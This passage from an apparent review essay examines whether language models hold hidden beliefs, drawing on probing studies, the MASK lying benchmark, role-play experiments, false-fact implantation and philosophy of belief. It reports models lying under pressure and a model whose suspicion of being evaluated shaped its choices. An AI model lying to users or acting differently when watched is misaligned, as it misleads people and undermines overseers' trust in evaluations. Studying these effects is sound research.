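Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores behind the answers. The model computes a score for "YES" and a score for "NO", and gives whichever answer scores higher. The "YES" score was always higher, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. The researchers therefore set a single threshold for this margin, fitted on other forms of argument, and counted the answer as "YES" only when the margin exceeded it. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

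| Qwen3 model | Answers, YES or NO only (% correct) | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 92.3 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 94.3 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe still outperformed the margin, but only slightly, and barely at all in the larger models. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge was in the model's own output scores, available to anyone who could see them. The base version of the smallest model also had the bias, so training on human feedback can't have created it.

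A similar check might shrink the gap that Yuchi and colleagues found in number comparisons, because two of their models almost always chose the second number.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Moving a threshold can't change the order of a model's scores, so a probe that ranks answers better than the model does is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) built their definition in *Inside-Out* on this idea. Take a question with a set $C$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any way of scoring an answer. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

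$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (c, w) \text{ with } S(c) > S(w)}{|C| \times |W|}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score from its hidden states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score from its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

Researchers tested three models with about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with some randomness, and a second language model judged which answers were correct. If a model never gave the reference answer, the researchers added it to that model's list of answers.

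One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
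| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all the questions and models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. Values of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, would differ by this much. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Repeating a question evidently won't always bring out information that a model contains. A preference for probable answers can't explain these rankings, because the model almost never gives the answers that the probe favoured. The probe might have learned such a preference in training, where the correct examples were answers the model gave when it always picked the most probable token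 and the wrong ones came from more random sampling.

A perfect ranking does not show a confident belief. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a probability of only 0.465, so it rated the answer as more likely wrong than right. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this is closer to confabulation than to "deception". Picking the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples also brought only a modest gain in accuracy, from 21.2% to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers.

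### A gap that is mostly about misconceptions

The kind of question matters at least as much as the model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately averaged the hidden states for correct and wrong answers, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. This simpler method worked about as well as the usual trained probe. They compared it with P(True) in Qwen2 7B on four sets of questions.

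| Questions | AUC of P(True) | AUC from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The gap is large for misconceptions and close to zero for ordinary questions. Its exact size depends on the set-up. In another comparison by the same researchers, P(True) reached 0.64 on TruthfulQA for the same model, which still leaves a large gap.

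Cho and colleagues explain that the model has picked up popular misconceptions and asserts them confidently. The model might also represent the truth while repeating what people usually say. But the probe may have learned only what a misconception sounds like. Many wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common claims, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a probe could score well by marking down anything that sounds like folklore.

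The probes' poor performance on other datasets supports this second reading. When Cho and colleagues trained the probes only on TruthfulQA, the average AUC on the other three datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. A probe that had found a general representation of truth should have done much better. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. A more general direction therefore does seem to exist, but training on misconceptions alone doesn't find it.

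The direction from TruthfulQA has some influence on what the model writes. Pushing Qwen2 7B's hidden states towards "correct" lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. If the model already had the right answers and needed only a push in this direction to give them, the improvement would probably be much larger.

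### How far truth probes generalise

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also found general truth directions, but with important exceptions. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Again, training on every kind of example together produced a direction that worked on all of them.

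The model may not rely on that general direction when it answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe can also fail when a statement is negated. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes classified such statements nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and country matched. Probes from the middle layers got both kinds of statement right.

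Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on harder statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. For simple facts, the truth direction in a bare statement was almost at right angles to the one that appeared when they asked the model whether the statement was correct. Internal truth scores therefore depend on how the model is prompted, much as its answers do.

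Haller and colleagues tested whether the internal score is more stable than the answer. They added typos to simple statements, changed their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. Both P(True) and the probes started at 0.96 or higher, and both fell as the wording became more unusual, but P(True) fell faster. The researchers retrained the probes on each altered version, so the probes' drop came at least partly from the representation of truth becoming harder to read, rather than only from using an old probe on new text.

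### From a better probe to a hidden belief

Researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false, so it may learn to combine cues in the model's hidden states that the model never combines. This possibility weakens a common argument for hidden beliefs, that if a probe reading only the hidden states is more accurate than the model's answers, the model must know more than its answers show.

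Suppose a hidden state contains five independent cues, each of which matches the truth 70% of the time. One might be whether the sentence sounds like folklore, and another whether its subject and object often appear together. If the model relies on one cue when it answers, it will be right 70% of the time. A linear probe can take the majority of all five, which would be right 84% of the time. The probe would be 14 points more accurate than the model, even though the model never computed the probe's answer.

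There is evidence that probes do exploit such cues. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, so it must have relied partly on how plausible the conclusions sounded. They also had models write their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did (0.95 against 0.82). The model's wrong answers were often unfinished.

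What a probe learns also depends on its labels. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two sets of probes on the same models. One set predicts the correct answer more accurately than the models answer. The other predicts the answer the model will give, often with more than 90% accuracy. The hidden states contain both kinds of information, and the first set's accuracy is no reason to call its predictions the model's real opinion. If the two labels agree on every training example, you can't tell from the training which one the probe has learned, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

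The best reply is that some facts are too specific for a probe to piece together from general cues. Gekhman and colleagues argue that recognising a statement as false may require only uncertainty about it, but ranking the right answer to a question above all the wrong ones is much more likely to require the fact itself. Their probe's training data did not include the answers to the test questions, so if the probe consistently picks the right manufacturer or spouse from a list of plausible ones, most of that information must come from the model.

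Villuri and colleagues' results support the reply in some cases. When invalid conclusions used the same words but swapped who did what, the probe's AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. Plausibility can't explain most of that difference, so the model must have computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

The reply is strongest if the information is specific to the model that the probe reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well, probably because models tend to get the same questions wrong. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none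 on mathematics.

So a model's hidden states contain some information about its own grasp of facts that another model's hidden states lack. But these probes predict whether an answer will be right, and a model could represent that without representing the right answer. Even when the hidden states contain the right answer, as they seem to for the Volvo B58, it is still an open question whether information that a model hardly ever uses in answering should count as a belief.

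## Experiments in which the truth about the model is known: instructed lies, role-play and planted facts

When a probe favours the right answer and the model gives the wrong one, researchers usually have to guess what the model took to be true. In some experiments they have better evidence, because they gave the model a reason to say something false or trained the falsehood into it. These experiments are the best available test of whether a disagreement between a model's answers and its activations can indicate dishonesty.

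### Honesty and accuracy

A model that says Madrid is on the coast may be mistaken or lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish the two by comparing what a model says under pressure, what it believes, and the truth. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth. It lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true. A model with a false belief can therefore be honest when it says something false, and can lie by saying something true.

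To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about a fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, they count the model as having no belief about the fact, so it can't be lying about it. They then put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Another language model judges what each reply asserts. On a sample of 150 examples, its verdicts agreed with people's 86.4% of the time.

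In tests of 30 models in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the relation with scale may matter more than the individual scores. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which counts everything except a lie as honest. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict.

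The benchmark doesn't use hidden states. It treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, so for cities it would compare two behavioural maps, one from neutral questions and one from questions asked under pressure. It would not detect a lie if the model gave the same false location both times. By this definition, most of the gaps between probes and answers in earlier experiments could not count as dishonesty, because the questions were neutral.

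### Why clear cases of lying are hard to obtain

Smith and colleagues doubt that benchmarks like this one can supply clear examples of strategic deception, because a false statement may be only a trained reflex. They compare this to a dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't acting on any idea of what the owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

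The model may also be playing a part. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which the benchmark would count as a lie. But it also described itself snapping to attention and looking the President in the eye, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK doesn't ask neutral questions in this category because the prompt provides the facts, but it is unclear whether the model believes the prompt.

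Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most kinds much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who was likely to have written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. But the questions may have raised doubts that the model didn't have while it was answering the prompts. Ren and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous reply had been a lie, its answer matched their verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. However, a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that what it had said was false.

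Sometimes the prompt seems to change the model's belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

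Researchers can usually find out what a model believes by asking in several different ways, but a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie in reply to the follow-up questions. People and animals reveal what they believe through their actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text, and nothing shows which of two contradictory statements is sincere. Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that take actions, such as programming agents. A model's written reasoning can also show that it is lying if it states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases might have learned to recognise the words rather than the deception.

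### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

If a model playing a part went on representing the truth internally, a probe could reveal the pretence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this often doesn't happen. They trained a truth probe on a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" after a question. To see how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated

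$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the true and false answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the false answers look truer to the probe than the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short conversation in which the user announces "opposite day" and the model gives two absurdly wrong answers. After this conversation, the margin for simple science questions became negative. The probe might have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so they retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples in which only the truth of an answer would predict its label.

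The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented them as if it had. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
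|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The hidden states followed much the same pattern. After the two long conversations, the margin stayed positive for basic science but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written had much less effect, even when it was about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues infer that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs need not have changed.

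The experiment covered only a few conversations. The probe reads the hidden state after the answer is in the text, so it's unclear whether this representation influences what the model says. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so studies that use smaller models, as researchers often do, may underestimate it.

So a model may be pretending even when its answers about where places are match its internal map. If it played a guide to a country where Madrid is a seaport, its internal map might also put Madrid on the coast, although the model would place the city correctly outside the role-play.

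### Training in a false fact

Researchers can try to make a model believe something false instead of asking it to say something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim was true. A language model used it to write many news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

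They did this separately for 24 claims, some plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival league in 2022) and others absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). For comparison, they tried to persuade the model through its instructions alone, using the most effective of 20 prompts.

To measure how deeply the model believed a claim, the researchers first checked whether it used the claim without being reminded. For example, if the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they applied a truth probe they had trained on general knowledge. The model passed this test only if the probe classified the false claim as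 true and the correct one as false.

Both prompting and training made the model use the false claims in its work, and both usually passed the probe test, except for the most absurd claims. When challenged with arguments, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the trained one usually defended it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting had not changed the underlying belief. If so, the probe was wrong about the prompted model, perhaps because it detected a role the model was playing, as in the conversations about chakras.

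But if a model gives way in an argument, that is weak evidence that it never held the view, since Jeong's small Qwen model often gave up correct answers too. Comparing prompting with training is more informative, because the same model faced the same arguments in both cases.

Even the trained model was sometimes inconsistent. After learning the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text. Neither response has to be dishonest, because the training may have changed how the model calculates without changing how it checks a text.

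A stricter probe detected differences that the ordinary one had missed. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They tested the probe on each of the 60 after training it to separate true from false on the other 59. It classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that, so the result doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe detected.

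Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to implant false facts with the convenience of prompting and the depth of training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a marked place before the document. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

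They also translated the model's middle-layer hidden states into words and counted words like "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the trained model, a false fact produced about as few as a true one. Yet the trained model backed down more often when a user expressed doubt than models that had each learned a single fact from thousands of documents. So the internal measure again suggested a deeper belief than the model's behaviour in arguments did.

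An extra round of training rewarded the model for relying on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This made its answers look more like real belief, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned not to say where the fact came from. Smith and colleagues make the more general point that researchers who plant a fact know what they tried to make the model believe, but have to use the same checks as for any other belief to find out whether they succeeded.

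### A consistent lie about one city

One of Sutradhar and Roger's false facts was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked questions such as how high above sea level Canada's capital is. Distances would allow a more thorough check, because if New York were in the Himalayas, its distances to London, Delhi and every other city would have to change together. Nobody appears to have used distances to look for lies, so the rest of this argument has not been tested experimentally.

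The 1,225 distances between pairs of cities on a list of fifty depend on only 97 numbers. Once the other cities' positions are fixed, Madrid's 49 distances depend only on its two coordinates. Suppose researchers ask a model for each distance in a separate conversation, so it can't see its earlier answers. If it made up a false distance each time, the answers would contradict one another.

Even a simple rule for lying would produce inconsistent distances. If the model added 10% to each of Madrid's true distances, it would put Madrid 1,155 km from Paris and 2,057 km from Berlin. But Paris is 880 km from Berlin, so the route through Paris would be 2,035 km, shorter than the claimed direct distance.

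If all 49 answers closely fitted a single false position, the fit could hardly be chance. The model would have to be computing them from something they have in common, such as a wrong position for Madrid or the position of a city it has confused with Madrid, unless it had memorised 49 false distances that someone else had worked out consistently.

A coherent false map would be evidence that its parts have a common source, but it wouldn't show whether the model was mistaken or pretending skilfully. Pretending without instructions would be especially hard, because the model would have to arrive at the same false position in every conversation with no memory of the others. A plan or habit from training could make that possible.

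We can learn even less from an incoherent map. The answers that are 10% too long could come from a clumsy lie or from a model that honestly overestimates distances from Madrid. Less regular contradictions could be random noise.

### Moving one city on purpose

An internal map could help only if lying and honest error affect it differently. Researchers could test this on an open-weight model that already places fifty cities well. They would make both maps under ordinary conditions, then again after instructing the model to answer as if Madrid were where Valencia is, about 300 km to the east. Using a real city's position would make the geometry easier. Finally, they would train a fresh copy of the model on documents that put Madrid there. If the internal map reflects what the model takes to be true, the results should look like this.

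| Condition | Madrid on the behavioural map | Madrid on the internal map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | True position | True position |
| Instruction to misplace Madrid | Near Valencia | True position |
| Training on false documents | Near Valencia | Near Valencia |

If the internal map changed in the same way in the last two conditions, we couldn't use it to distinguish pretence from error. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility, since an instruction to misplace Madrid might shift the hidden states too.

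The researchers would have to record the hidden states with the instruction in place, because the hidden state for "Madrid" alone couldn't reflect an instruction that wasn't in the prompt. They would also need a control prompt that mentions Valencia without the instruction, in case the mention alone moves Madrid. They should keep the probe fixed, so that any change on the map comes from the model rather than from retraining the probe. But a probe that relies on Madrid being in Spain could still miss the move, so they should also measure distances between hidden states. And they would have to examine each city separately, as in the four-town example, instead of relying on one correlation.

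A model that misplaces Madrid on request is following instructions, so even a clear result wouldn't show what happens when a model lies for its own purposes. A second experiment could give the model an incentive to misplace Madrid without telling it to, then remove the incentive to see whether the model misplaces Madrid only when the incentive is present.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which can change their answers. In 96% of runs in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's audit of the model found internal signs that such suspicions had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published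 little about how much these suspicions changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

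## What would make either map the model's belief

Suppose that a model's hidden states correctly place Portland, Oregon, north of Toronto, but the model answers that Toronto is further north. Truong and colleagues found models that give this answer, though they did not examine hidden states. Suppose also that experiments rule out measurement error, a badly worded question and lying. We still wouldn't know whether the model believes that Portland is further north, because that depends on what a belief is.

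The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines belief as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. We can believe something without thinking about it, as most people believe they have a head. The definition leaves open whether the attitude is a state inside the believer or a way of behaving. Downes (2025) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's summary of the two main positions. Representationalists hold that a person believes something when the right kind of representation plays the right causal role in their thinking. Dispositionalists hold that a person believes something when they tend to act, feel and think in the right pattern.

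### Four requirements for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for a model's beliefs in its hidden states because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. Economists, for example, can pay people for forecasts in a way that rewards honesty. If someone announces a probability $x$, they receive $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure that Portland is further north can expect 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents by announcing 1. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

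Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model's behaviour consists almost entirely of text, while researchers can read and change every number inside the model. The point about text is weaker for models that work as programming agents, since they do more than answer questions.

They hope to find an internal representation of truth, something in the network that marks a statement as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A map of cities doesn't mark statements as true or false, but we can still ask how far it would meet their four requirements, which are all matters of degree.

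The representation should be accurate about things we expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. For a similar reason, Donald Davidson thought that someone interpreting an unknown language should start with obvious matters and assume that its speakers are mostly right about them. The world maps from Llama-2 meet the accuracy requirement fairly well, but the maps of New York City don't.

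We can't use accuracy in the Portland case to decide which map is the model's belief there. If we always chose the more accurate map, a model could never have a false belief about anything its hidden states represented correctly, so we have to judge accuracy on other cities. A representation can also be accurate by accident, because many properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested truth probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements.

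The representation should also be coherent, meaning roughly consistent and independent of wording. If a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe the dog is to the left of the cup. The same representation should work for combinations of statements, such as two facts joined by "and". Without some coherence, we couldn't say the model takes the world to be one way rather than another.

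A map's consistency is weak evidence that the model believes it, because no map with a single marker for each city can show Portland both north and south of Toronto. A probe that gives every city two coordinates would produce a consistent map even from random numbers. Checking whether Portland stays in the same place when its name appears in a recipe, a news report and a question about latitude would be more informative. Maps are also bad at expressing combinations of claims, as there is no obvious way to draw "either Portland or Boston is north of Toronto".

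Uniformity means the same method should work for beliefs about cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is practical. A method that works only on subjects where we already know what the model believes wouldn't tell us much. A coordinate probe fails this requirement because it reads only location. Even within geography, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes misplaced countries that were missing from the probes' training data.

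The last requirement is that the model should use the representation when it decides what to write, as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone who wants to save money and asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for 50 dollars and one for 75. If researchers push the model's hidden state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the more expensive one.

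Researchers could shift the model's hidden states until its internal map put Portland south of Toronto. If this changed nothing the model wrote, the map would fail the requirement. The model might instead start to say that Portland has shorter days in June, but still give the same answer about which city is further north. It would then be using the map for only some questions. Cacioli's results for numbers show why this needs testing, since the layer with the clearest geometry in Llama had little special influence on the model's comparisons.

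If the internal map, or a mark of truth based on it, met these requirements, the model could believe that Portland is further north and still answer "Toronto". The main attraction of representational views is that they allow for lying, which requires a belief that differs from what the liar says. Schwitzgebel objects that these views assume too much about how minds are built. People attributed beliefs to one another successfully long before anyone could look inside a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, but defend theirs as suited to systems with limited behaviour and accessible internals. They think that if no representation meets the requirements, describing models as having beliefs will probably not be very useful.

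### A match that the model exploits

Hidden states might match the positions of cities without representing them. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy, but the brain still would not represent those asteroids.

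Many philosophers therefore hold that a match gives a structure its content only if the system uses that match. The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

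One of Williams's two conditions for exploitation is that processing in the system must be sensitive to the internal relations that match the world. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of such sensitivity in language models. They took the vector that a model adds when it gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model processed other countries. The model then produced Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia, although the change had no effect in 37% of cases.

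The system must also succeed at its tasks because its internal relations match the world rather than something else. For a language model, the obvious alternative is that they match patterns in text, since nearby cities tend to appear in the same articles. These patterns can differ from geographical facts. "Australia", for example, may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital. Williams suggests adjusting the hidden states to match either the world or the text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

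Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' hidden states away from the true coordinates of the city in a prompt, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the states towards the true coordinates helped slightly. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing how closely the hidden states fit the patterns of words, so the result doesn't show whether the models rely on the states' match with the true coordinates or with those patterns.

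Whether a system has succeeded depends on how it came to behave as it does. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something else has failed. Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting probable words. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer from a base model, because it would still be the most probable next word, but it would be a mistake from a model trained to answer truthfully.

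By the same reasoning, if most people who write about Portland and Toronto wrongly assume that Toronto is further north, a base model with a perfect internal map should still answer "Toronto". Williams describes a model like this, which starts with accurate geography and then moves its answer away from the truth to imitate a badly informed writer. The disagreement between its maps would be a sign that it was doing its task well.

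Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that models trained only on text can represent the world. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages, including some about coconuts, without ever encountering a coconut. Williams replies that a match between a system's internal states and the world could still explain why the system succeeds with text, but considers it an open question whether this happens in actual models. Even if it does, a model could represent something without believing it, just as someone who imagines Portland on the equator represents it there without believing it is there.

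### A map to steer by

In his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, Frank Ramsey called belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". *The Next Swan* explains that he understood a belief as a mental state that tends to produce certain actions. How strongly someone believes something depends on what they would do because of it, not on how sure they feel.

This picture suits evidence from distances better than the idea that beliefs are like sentences in the head. *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp, 2018) argues that maps have a holistic structure that sentences lack. If we move one name on a seating chart, we change that person's position relative to everyone else. In a list of sentences, we could change "Ann sits next to Bob" and leave the rest alone, even if the list became inconsistent. A model with map-like beliefs should therefore make errors that are consistent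 with each other, like the distances in the introduction that all put Madrid 250 km too far east.

In *Thinking with maps*, Camp argued against assuming that thought must be built like language, and David Lewis also compared belief to a map in that debate. Camp's later paper is only about physical maps, but one of its examples suggests an experiment on models. A map of the night sky might have separate markers for the Morning Star and the Evening Star, although both are Venus. Similarly, a model might have "Portland" in the right place and "the largest city in Oregon" somewhere else. Researchers who recorded hidden states only for city names would miss this.

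By Ramsey's description, a map is a belief only if we steer by it. When the model judges which city is further north, it seems to steer by the positions of Canada and the United States. The accurate map in its hidden states could count as a belief only if the model relies on it for other purposes.

*Mapping content* argues that the cognitive maps mammals use to find their way are probably unlike beliefs, because they seem to be built differently from states that involve concepts. A rat may have an excellent map of a maze without any concept of a corridor. A follower of Ramsey can reply that the comparison with maps concerns what beliefs do, not how they are built. But a list of sentences could guide behaviour too, so on this view the shape of the hidden states would be no reason in itself to call them beliefs.

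### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Smith and colleagues adopt Daniel Dennett's approach to belief for language models. On this approach, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief and suitable goals, whatever its internal structure. They compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent who notices the habit can exploit it, but the program may contain nothing that stands for discovered attacks, because each may come from a separate search through possible moves.

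Schwitzgebel similarly ties each belief to a cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would consider typical of someone who has it. A person who believes that Toronto is further north will say so, expect longer days there in June and be surprised by an atlas that shows otherwise. On this view, a model that gives the corresponding answers across many tasks believes this too, and an accurate internal map that has no effect on what the model does is not a belief.

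This approach lets researchers attribute beliefs without first deciding which layer or probe to trust. But it seems to misclassify a thorough liar, since a model that gave the same false answer in every situation would count as believing it. Dispositionalists can reply that most liars behave differently when something depends on the truth. A programming agent might tell its user that Toronto is further north than Portland, then write a calendar program that correctly gives Portland the longer days in June. Its dispositions as a whole would not fit a sincere belief that Toronto is further north.

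Even if a language model is an agent, we would need some idea of its goals to infer its beliefs. Smith and colleagues note that we can often infer what an animal believes because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. We're unsure what the model believes or wants.

They also warn that some questions about belief may have no exact answer. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no belief about where in the home it is. A coordinate probe will give Portland's latitude to as many decimal places as we like, but the model's behaviour may only support saying that it believes the city is in the north-western United States.

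Representationalists object that saying a model tends to answer "Toronto" doesn't explain why it does. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's changes to older forms of dispositionalism, such as adding thoughts and feelings to outward behaviour, do not succeed. Dispositionalists can still accept that hidden states explain a model's behaviour. They only deny that everything researchers find in those states is a belief.

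### People whose words and reactions differ

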